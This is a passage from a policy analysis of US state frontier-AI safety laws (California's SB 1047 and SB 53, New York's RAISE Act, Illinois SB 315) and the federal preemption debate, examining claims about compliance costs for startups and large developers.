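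Opponents also worried that regulators would lower the thresholds. Ng warned that the Frontier Model Division could change the amount of fine-tuning compute that triggered the bill, so that even small teams might have to hire an auditor. He was right about the June text, which set no cost floor for fine-tuning and let the Division change the compute threshold every year. Wiener had told Y Combinator that startups were safe because the bill applied only to developers who spent $100 million on training or used "massive amounts of compute" on fine-tuning. His reply described the threshold in the bill accurately but did not account for the Division's power to change it. Under the final text, a state agency could still change the compute thresholds but not the $100 million threshold, as Inside Global Tech notes, or the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Zvi, who supported the bill, emphasised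 in *Guide to SB 1047* that lowering either figure would take another law.

A startup might still spend more than $100 million on one training run. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over that amount. Such a company might be new, but it is hardly small, and it would not necessarily spend all the money it raised on computing for a single model. NVCA's own figures suggest that such spending would be unusual. It counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. A few giants pull that average up, so the typical startup had probably raised much less.

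### Liability after fine-tuning

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June text did call a modified copy a "covered model derivative", as Foley & Lardner (2024) explained in July. But the duties fell on the "developer", which the bill defined as whoever originally trained the model or fine-tuned it enough to cross the separate threshold.

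Suppose a university lab downloads a covered model, fine-tunes it with $50,000 of compute and publishes the result. Under the June text, the lab's version is a derivative, but the lab is not a developer and has no testing, auditing or reporting duties. If someone later uses that version in an attack, the attorney general can ask whether the original developer did enough to prevent it. Someone harmed in the attack might also sue the lab under ordinary negligence law, but could have done so without SB 1047.

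Wiener made this last point to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, but he understated the liability that the bill added. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. According to the Assembly committee's analysis in June, an imminent threat to public safety was also enough. The final text also let the attorney general seek a court order over a violation without showing harm or an imminent threat. These powers matter to the large developers who had duties under the bill, but they don't extend those duties to university labs.

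The final text would have voided contract terms that passed a large developer's risk on to others, such as a promise by customers to pay any penalties. Small firms working as contractors for a covered developer would have had duties of their own, but only to protect whistleblowers.

The claim that small developers would become liable for fine-tuning was wrong, except that until August a gap in the bill let regulators lower the threshold. The original developer remained responsible and could not shift that responsibility to anyone else, which gave large developers a reason to consider not publishing their weights.

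### Large developers withholding open weights

Opponents' best argument on behalf of startups and academics was that these groups would lose access to free models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, monitor users and withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the copies. The same duty of care is therefore harder to meet with an open model.

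The April text made open release nearly impossible for the most capable models. A developer could avoid most duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, including any that outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning. The AI Alliance argued that fine-tuning can add almost any capability to a model, so hardly any model would qualify for this exemption.

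Andreessen Horowitz was also right about a flaw in the shutdown duty. The June definition limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but set no such limit for the covered model itself. Wiener had written on July 1 that recent amendments made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and he repeated this assurance to Representative Zoe Lofgren in August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). Legislators added the missing limit a few days later.

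After the August amendments, a developer could publish a covered model's weights if it had tested the model, including for the effects of later modification, and had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The final text also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. The bill did not ban open weights, although some opponents claimed it did. But if tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, the developer could probably offer it only through a monitored service. Startups and academics would then have been unable to modify the model themselves, although preventing such a release was also the purpose of the bill.

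The bill might also have discouraged developers from publishing safe models, because they could not be sure what a court would later consider an "unreasonable risk" and would remain responsible for copies they could no longer change. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Chamber of Progress, called this "indefinite liability". In his letters to the investors and to Lofgren, Wiener responded to concerns about open source mainly by explaining the limits of the shutdown duty. He didn't explain how a developer could show reasonable care for a model that anyone might alter.

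Nobody could say how many models companies would have withheld. Lofgren, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), wrote that Meta had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. Andreessen Horowitz cited the same decision and another by Apple. Apple's decision concerned an EU competition law, which has little to do with testing for catastrophic risk. Meta's is more relevant because it involved a Llama model, but withholding a model from one region is different from not publishing its weights anywhere. Both companies also had an interest in showing that regulation has drawbacks for consumers.

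The R Street coalition accepted that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually disappear. That loss would have been limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and small developers could have gone on using cheaper open models without restriction. The coalition's fear was reasonable in June and weaker by September, but the amendments did not remove it.

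### The expense of establishing that one is exempt

A company that a law doesn't cover may still have to pay someone to confirm this. Under the April text, a developer whose model met the compute or performance test could claim an exemption before training by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the model was safe enough. Because the performance test set no minimum cost, it might in time have covered small developers with efficient training methods. They would then have had to compare their models on benchmarks that the bill didn't name and swear to the result.

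The June amendments replaced this exemption with simple thresholds, below which developers did not have to file anything. Midha objected that nobody knew what counted towards the $100 million, and asked about salaries, data, failed training runs and human feedback. The June text resolved part of this question. It counted only computing power, priced at average cloud rates when training began, and so excluded salaries and data purchases.

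Most small developers could have checked their status with a single multiplication. A university lab that rents 500 chips for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour spends $720,000, less than 1% of the bill's $100 million threshold. The calculation would matter only to a company whose computing costs were close to the threshold. Such a company might need advice on whether to include earlier experimental runs, which the text did not settle, and the R Street coalition feared that state officials would investigate its finances. But a company of that size could afford a lawyer, and the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment of their costs.

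Operators of very large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model and ask about their plans. This requirement would not have affected an ordinary startup or research group, which would have used less compute than that.

### Who changed position

Anthropic changed its position more than any other large developer. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered this kind of regulation premature, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). After the August amendments, he wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

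Others kept objecting after the bill was amended, sometimes in the same words. NVCA's letter of August 6 quoted the test for hazardous capabilities that legislators had deleted in June. Engine acknowledged that the thresholds had improved but still objected to certifying safety before training, although by then the bill required only a protocol at that stage. On September 12, three weeks after the last amendments, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill. OpenAI also sent a letter opposing it in August. Lovely's *Lies and deception* criticises that letter for relying on the opposition of members of Congress and making few arguments of its own.

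Because the letter cites a deleted clause, it is poor evidence about the bill that legislators were considering. The mistake may have been careless, since the text changed often and trade groups reuse their letters. Some opponents also had objections that amendments could not fix. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that the law should punish people who misuse models, not those who build them. His position is coherent, but no threshold could have satisfied it, so he would have opposed the bill even if it had cost startups nothing.

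### Who spoke for small developers

Many of the groups that defended small developers also had links to large ones. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill or belonged to organisations that did, such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Transformer cautions that members don't necessarily share all their trade group's positions. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI, which the bill was meant to cover.

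These links don't make the arguments wrong. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in nearly 100 companies that develop AI, so it had a stake in startups as well as in OpenAI. But the links undermine the claim by Midha and others that the bill was a plot by the leading companies to shut out competitors. Transformer also found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill.

The bill's supporters had interests too. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Goldman reports that the allied Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. That movement is strongly concerned with extinction risks from AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, supported the bill.

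Some small developers and researchers spoke for themselves, mostly against the bill. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman in July that he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same". He objected to the perjury clause, which legislators later removed, and to an unelected board applying vague standards. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the small research company Answer.AI, warned of "undue burdens on AI development", and Chamber of Progress also listed individual model developers and researchers among the opponents. The Y Combinator signatories were also startups, but ITPro describes them as working in fields such as healthcare and finance. The bill would have placed no direct duties on companies that build products on other people's models, so it could have harmed most of them only by making those models less available.

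Academics disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it.

Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-model sharing platform Hugging Face, took neither side. He told Goldman he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but pointed out that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models and help outsiders understand the technology. Few such groups could spend $100 million on one model. Any that did would have had the same duties as a company, because SB 1047 did not exempt academic or nonprofit developers.

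## The narrower state laws of 2025 and 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Senator Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. Legislators in all three states left out most of what opponents had called unworkable in SB 1047. In California and Illinois, trade groups still objected to the cost, often on behalf of startups that the laws hardly affect, while the leading developers mostly supported the laws or stayed neutral.

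### What SB 53 left out

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. SB 53 requires them to publish and follow their own safety framework. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for senators before the final vote, calls this a "narrower, transparency-focused approach".

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
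| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million in compute on a model above 10^26 operations | A model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
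| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The revenue threshold addresses the complaint that a young company might spend more than $100 million on training. A startup that spent $300 million on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and earned $50 million last year would have had every duty in SB 1047. Under SB 53, it must provide a basic transparency report and incident reports. A large company can't stay under the threshold by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary, because the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control.

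This relief reduces safety because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales does not have to publish a framework, however dangerous its model is.

SB 53 also reduces legal uncertainty. Developers know what their framework requires because they wrote it, and the ban on misleading statements about risk exempts any statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must still send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, of the risks from their internal use of their models.

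CSIS found that legislators added an outside audit requirement to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

Eight business groups still opposed the bill in September 2025, including TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce. The committee's analysis quotes a ninth, Chamber of Progress, which claimed the bill's "extensive protocols create a heavy administrative burden" for startups and smaller companies. The final text imposes those protocols only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Chamber of Progress also objected to a $100 million compute threshold that is not in the final text, so it was probably describing an earlier draft, as NVCA had done with SB 1047.

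Chamber of Progress had a better argument about redactions. Developers may redact their published documents but must describe and justify the redactions, and the group feared that these explanations could expose a weakness. The statute mostly addresses this by requiring only as much explanation as the reason for secrecy allows.

The bill's supporters overstated their case too. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project wrote that SB 53 "would impose no burden on smaller companies", but a small company above the compute threshold does have a light burden. The coalition also described a power for the attorney general to change the definition of a large developer, but the enacted law doesn't include that power. Neither side estimated what compliance would cost a company. The committee's estimates cover only the state's expenses, such as about $2 million a year for eight staff at the Department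 of Justice.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, and that version was much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

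| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, plus models distilled from these for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million in compute spent on frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a qualifying harm | 100 or more | More than 50 |
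| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The penalty in the last column comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Before the amendments passed, the law firm Kilpatrick expected a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations.

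MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers replaced much of the June text with California's. California's law contains neither the ban on deployment nor the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. The ban could have been expensive, since a developer might have had to hold back a model without knowing what a court would call unreasonable. Keeping records of tests that a company is running anyway costs far less, and outsiders can't check the results without them. Considering cost alone, lawmakers had good reason to clarify the ban but hardly any to drop the record-keeping duty.

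Some of the amendments went against the developers. They lowered the casualty threshold and added loss of control over a model to the list of risks. The amendments also gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which could clarify the developers' duties or add new ones.

The New York State Senate's original version of the bill mentioned audit reports and had a section on employees' rights, but the version that legislators passed in June had neither. Two papers get this wrong. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* states that the signed bill required outside audits every year, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, claims that the state had passed an audit requirement. CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to the audits but doesn't name the opponents, who had won before Hochul began to negotiate.

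### Illinois and the missing auditors

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 in May 2026 and the House unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements take effect a year later. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

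The auditor's main job is to compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework. The company may require the auditor to work on company premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. It must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged in Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could keep all its promises and still release a risky model.

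The trade association NetChoice (2026) told legislators that the audit was an "impossible compliance burden". The bill required audits to follow "generally accepted" standards, but nobody had written standards for frontier safety or certified anyone to apply them. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) agreed that there were too few qualified auditors and asked Illinois to wait for results from California and New York. Waiting wouldn't have settled the dispute over audits, though, because neither state requires one.

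Auditing standards were in fact lacking. Even the NYU Stern Center, which supports the law, wants better auditing methods, suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and notes that some companies' frameworks are too vague to audit. But "impossible" is too strong for a duty that starts about 18 months after the governor signed the bill. Checking whether a company kept written promises is also much easier than measuring how dangerous its model is. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. As the sponsor, he had an interest in believing this, and his claim will remain untested until companies try to hire those firms.

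Legislators responded to these complaints by postponing the audit from 2027 to 2028 and clarifying who could perform it, after a Republican senator objected that his next-door neighbour would qualify (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). TechNet and NetChoice still objected to the amended bill.

NetChoice's other objections are weaker. It criticised a ban on models posing "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of "child safety risk". The enacted law's sections on frameworks and incident reports contain no such ban, and its definitions do not include child safety risk. NetChoice also predicted that developers would leave for other states. But the disclosure requirement applies to any large developer that deploys a frontier model in Illinois, wherever its researchers work, so a company that moved would do little to reduce its compliance burden unless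 it also gave up its Illinois customers.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers or none. But startups with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. That may be true, but a company with that much revenue can afford lawyers.

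He had a stronger case when he warned that small companies adapting large open models might count as frontier developers. Under the Illinois bill, a modified model's compute includes the original training run. Unlike California's law, the bill does not specify that the developer itself must have used that much computing power. A startup that fine-tunes a very large open model might therefore need legal advice on whether the law applies. If it does, the startup must provide a basic transparency report and incident reports. None of these opponents quantified the burden of the audit or of anything else in the bill.

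### The White House and Utah

Utah's HB 286 failed even though it was about as narrow as SB 53. It used the same compute threshold and applied its main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Developers of popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued.

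On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill it considered "unfixable". Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, wrote the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

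The passage quoted from the letter doesn't mention compliance costs. An opponent worried about cost would normally say which duties to cut, but calling the bill "unfixable" implies that no cuts would be enough. The opposition more likely came from the administration's general campaign against state AI laws at the time than from anything particular to HB 286.

### Support from OpenAI and Anthropic

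Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said that the law's requirements largely matched the company's existing practices. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose the bill, although both stressed that they wanted federal law to override state rules. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, and Anthropic suggested some of the amendments. OpenAI argued that a law aimed at the most capable models would let smaller companies thrive.

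Their support is good evidence that companies like them can bear the direct cost, since they will pay for the audits themselves. It is much less useful for judging the cost to a large developer with weaker safety practices, which would have more to change. It also isn't evidence about indirect costs, such as those that arise when customers ask startups for the same documents.

In September 2026 the two companies also backed two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, a step towards the certification that NetChoice found missing in Illinois. The original SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would be valuable to a large developer, so support for SB 813 does not simply show a willingness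 to bear more cost.

### SB 53 and the earlier predictions

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so it offers a first check on predictions that safety rules would drive developers out of California, keep models off the market and end the release of open weights. Published comparisons of the state laws, including the one by CSIS, mostly cover the text of the laws, not what companies have done since. There is no systematic record of departures, withheld models or open releases under SB 53, so any of these may have happened without being counted.

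The best-known withheld model of 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company restricted in April. SB 53 probably did not cause the restriction. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release publicly, and CSIS describes its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. SB 53 would have allowed a general release as long as Anthropic published its risk assessments and followed its own framework. In June the federal government blocked access to Mythos for people who are not US citizens, so anyone counting withheld models would also have to separate the effects of state and federal policy.

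If fewer companies published open weights this year, it would be similarly hard to blame SB 53. The law treats publishing a model's weights like any other release. The developer must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include its risk assessments. The law does not require developers to shut down copies or prevent harm from modified versions, the requirements in SB 1047 that worried open-source developers.

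Brookings also says companies might respond by keeping their models just below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Outsiders would find the first difficult to detect.

The law requires developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, so outsiders can read part of what they produce under it. Many of these documents would exist anyway, since the twelve safety policies METR counted were public before SB 53 took effect. Wisor told Illinois legislators that three leading developers had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Such admissions suggest that the published evaluations are sometimes informative, but a state law may not have prompted them.

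Most of what companies have filed with California is secret. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on incidents, but only with anonymous, combined figures. These will show how much companies reported, but probably not which companies reported nothing.

Even a complete record would only partly test what opponents predicted for SB 1047, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the provisions they objected to most, which were its liability, shutdown duty and ban on unreasonable risk. If developers stay in California and keep publishing open models, that will be evidence against Chamber of Progress's claim about SB 53 that disclosure rules alone drive developers away, but it will not show that they would have done the same under SB 1047. CSIS also found that the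 bills that became law were those closest to existing industry practice, so legislators had largely removed the expensive parts before anyone could observe their effects.

The Illinois audit will be a harder test. By the end of 2028, large developers will either have found qualified auditors or be able to show that they tried and failed. Audit invoices would provide the cost figure that both sides lacked in 2026.

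## The state patchwork argument and federal preemption

A state law that is cheap to obey on its own can add to a large burden if many other states pass different versions. Technology companies call this a patchwork, and since 2025 they and their allies have asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. The first proposals included no federal rules, but later ones would replace the state duties with national ones, some of them stricter.

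### The case for a single national rule

A developer usually sells the same model in every state. If each legislature regulates it separately, the developer's lawyers have to read every law, decide which ones apply and watch for amendments. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the trade group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, describes other burdens. Engineers spend time on features for particular states instead of improving the product. Separate rules also split the country into smaller markets, some of which may not be worth serving. If one state lets people sue over an AI tool, insurers may refuse to cover it, which can keep it off the market in other states too.

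Differing state definitions of AI add to the work of compliance. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, raised this problem at a Washington conference in December 2026. A product might count as AI in one state but not in the next, and its maker would have to pay for legal advice to find out.

Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. If, hypothetically, following one state's law costs any company $50,000 a year in legal work, following twenty such laws costs $1 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $2 million, so the small company might withdraw from some states.

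Even some opponents of preemption accept part of the patchwork argument. In May 2025, Representative Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called a proposed ban on state AI laws a giveaway to the technology industry, but she agreed that a patchwork "is not good for innovation, for business, or consumers" (Trahan, 2025).

Supporters of preemption often complain both that state regulation is increasingly fragmented and that a few states could set standards for the whole country. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress also published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, makes both complaints. They conflict, because if every developer follows California's rules nationwide, each has only one set of rules to follow. Texans may still object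 that they didn't elect California's legislators, but that objection is about who makes the rules, not the cost of complying with them.

### What CCIA counted

CCIA's main evidence of fragmentation is that state legislators introduced 1,134 bills to regulate AI in 2025 and enacted 131. Companies don't have to comply with a bill that fails, though they may pay someone to track it. New York's legislators introduced 131 bills and enacted five, while North Dakota's enacted ten of twelve. Texas, North Dakota, Utah, Maryland and Montana account for 50 of the 131 new laws.

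The 131 do not include any of the three state laws on frontier safety. Wagener took his data from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on July 10, 2025, before any of the three became law.

Wagener's table gives only totals for each state, so readers can't tell how many of the laws bind private companies. A law that sets up a study group counts the same as one that regulates developers. He also assumes that each future law will conflict with a law in at least one other state, but gives no example of two existing laws that conflict.

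The count shows that states are legislating a great deal on AI, and a company that sells hiring software or chatbots may well have to follow many state laws. But the count is poor evidence of the burden on frontier developers, who by December 2026 had three state safety laws aimed specifically at them.

### Where the $600 billion comes from

CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The total consists of $39 billion in cheaper government contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

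For the contracts, Wagener starts with the $126 billion a year the government spends on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or about $1.3 trillion over ten years. He assumes AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

He gives no source for the 20%. The multiplication also works only if 20% means 20 more workers in every hundred. If 40 in every hundred would use AI anyway and adoption rises by a fifth, only eight more in every hundred would use it. The gain would then be 1.2% and the saving about $16 billion. The government would get the full saving only if contractors cut their prices by as much as their costs fell.

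The tax figure has a more serious problem in that Wagener attributes the entire economic gain projected from AI to preemption. Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. The federal government usually collects 17.3% of GDP, so Wagener calculates $114 billion in extra revenue for 2035 and $561 billion for the decade. His figure would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force, but he claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly".

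A defensible version would use this formula:

extra revenue from preemption = share of AI's economic gain that state laws would prevent × $561 billion

Preemption would bring in $56 billion if state laws prevented a tenth of the gain, or $5.6 billion if they prevented a hundredth. Wagener offers no evidence for either share or any other.

Even if the $600 billion figure were correct, it would not measure compliance costs. About 94% of it is tax revenue from a larger economy, not money that companies spend on compliance or would save. Wagener doesn't estimate how many hours a company spends on a state law, what those hours cost or how many companies are affected. His total also covers every kind of state AI law, so no part of it can be assigned to frontier safety rules.

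Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The contract saving was larger, at $65 billion, because Wagener assumed a 25% productivity gain. The tax revenue was smaller, at $204 billion, partly because he added the same $120 billion to GDP every year. His source had predicted faster growth, so the gain should have risen each year, and the November version corrects this. But the total more than doubled between the two versions without any new evidence about what state laws cost.

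CCIA published the $600 billion figure while Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. CFO Dive reported the figure as a saving from preemption and noted that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

### Complying in both California and New York

A more useful test is what a company that already complies with California's SB 53 must add to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Gluck compares the two laws clause by clause in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, using New York's amended text. The table draws mainly on that comparison and covers large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

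| | California | New York | What satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe how the company "approaches" ten matters | Describe how it "handles" the same ten | One document |
| Transparency report | At or before a model's release | Same | One report |
| Incident with no imminent danger | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | One investigation on New York's schedule, and two reports |
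| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years and after material changes, plus a share of the program's costs | A separate New York filing |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous reporting channel | No provision | California's rules |
| Changing the rules | Officials recommend new definitions to the legislature | The Department of Financial Services can write rules | Lawyers follow both |

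Gluck also lists a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations in New York, but the final text does not include it. In any case, a difference in penalties would not change what a company must do to comply.

The most demanding difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. If staff have good reason on Monday morning to believe that someone has stolen a model's weights and people have been hurt as a result, the company must tell New York by Thursday morning, perhaps before it has finished investigating. It can send California the same report or wait for a fuller one. The company may need more staff on call to meet New York's deadline, but it would also need them under a national 72-hour rule. Preemption would remove that cost only if Congress chose a longer deadline, which would weaken the rule as well as make it uniform.

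The differences between the two states' laws probably add little cost for a company with $500 million in revenue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has four incidents a year and spends five hours adapting each report for the second state, at $120 an hour, for a total of $2,400. If New York's disclosure statement takes 80 hours every two years, it adds $4,800 a year, and 200 hours of outside legal advice at $500 an hour adds $100,000. The total is $107,200, or about 0.02% of revenue. Ten more states with similar laws would bring the extra cost to about $1.2 million a year, or 0.2%. These estimates leave out New York's fee, which could be the largest item because only a handful of companies will share the office's expenses.

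In this example, nearly all the money goes to legal advice. That supports the industry's complaint that lawyers profit from differences among state laws, but it also suggests a less drastic remedy than preemption. States could accept each other's forms, or copy each other's definitions, as New York and Illinois have mostly done.

The argument about small firms is weak against these laws, which exempt such firms from most duties. It is stronger against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) points out that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers must comply alongside the largest laboratories.

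### Duties that differ and duties that conflict

Two state laws conflict if a company can't obey one without breaking the other. California and New York have different reporting deadlines, but a company can meet both. Disclosure laws seldom conflict, because a company can usually publish more or file another form. Laws about how a product must work are more likely to conflict, since one state may require a feature that another forbids.

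Schruers gave an example from online safety, where some laws make services verify their users' ages while others restrict collecting or storing the personal information needed to do so. A service might satisfy both by checking a user's age and deleting the data immediately, but not if it also had to keep proof of the check. Congress could reasonably settle such a conflict. Gluck's comparison of the California and New York frontier laws does not identify a similar conflict.

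New York could still use its rulemaking power to create a conflict with California's rules. It is more likely to impose further duties stricter than California's, and developers would then have to decide whether to apply them everywhere.

### From a moratorium to a federal floor

The campaign in Congress to preempt state AI laws began in 2025 with a proposed ten-year moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium, reports that Senator Ted Cruz brought the House proposal to the Senate without its exemption for criminal laws. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement to federal broadband money. The think tank argued that states could still lose access to an entire $42.5 billion program. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

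In November, President Trump and House Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the defense bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen asking instead for national protections as a floor. The Institute for Law & AI concluded during this debate that any new moratorium would probably need to come with substantive federal rules.

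Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disputes the president's power to override state laws by order. In March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework.

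Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. For three years, it would have preempted state laws on AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. That would include the testing and security measures that the state frontier laws focus on. In exchange, the draft would have required large frontier developers nationwide to publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits.

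Trahan's office described the laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and listed others as preempted, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no such distinction in the bill. The draft would also have replaced part of a California requirement to watermark AI-generated media with voluntary standards, which would have been uniform but which no company would have had to follow.

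The sponsors narrowed their proposal in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that it would bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary names the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

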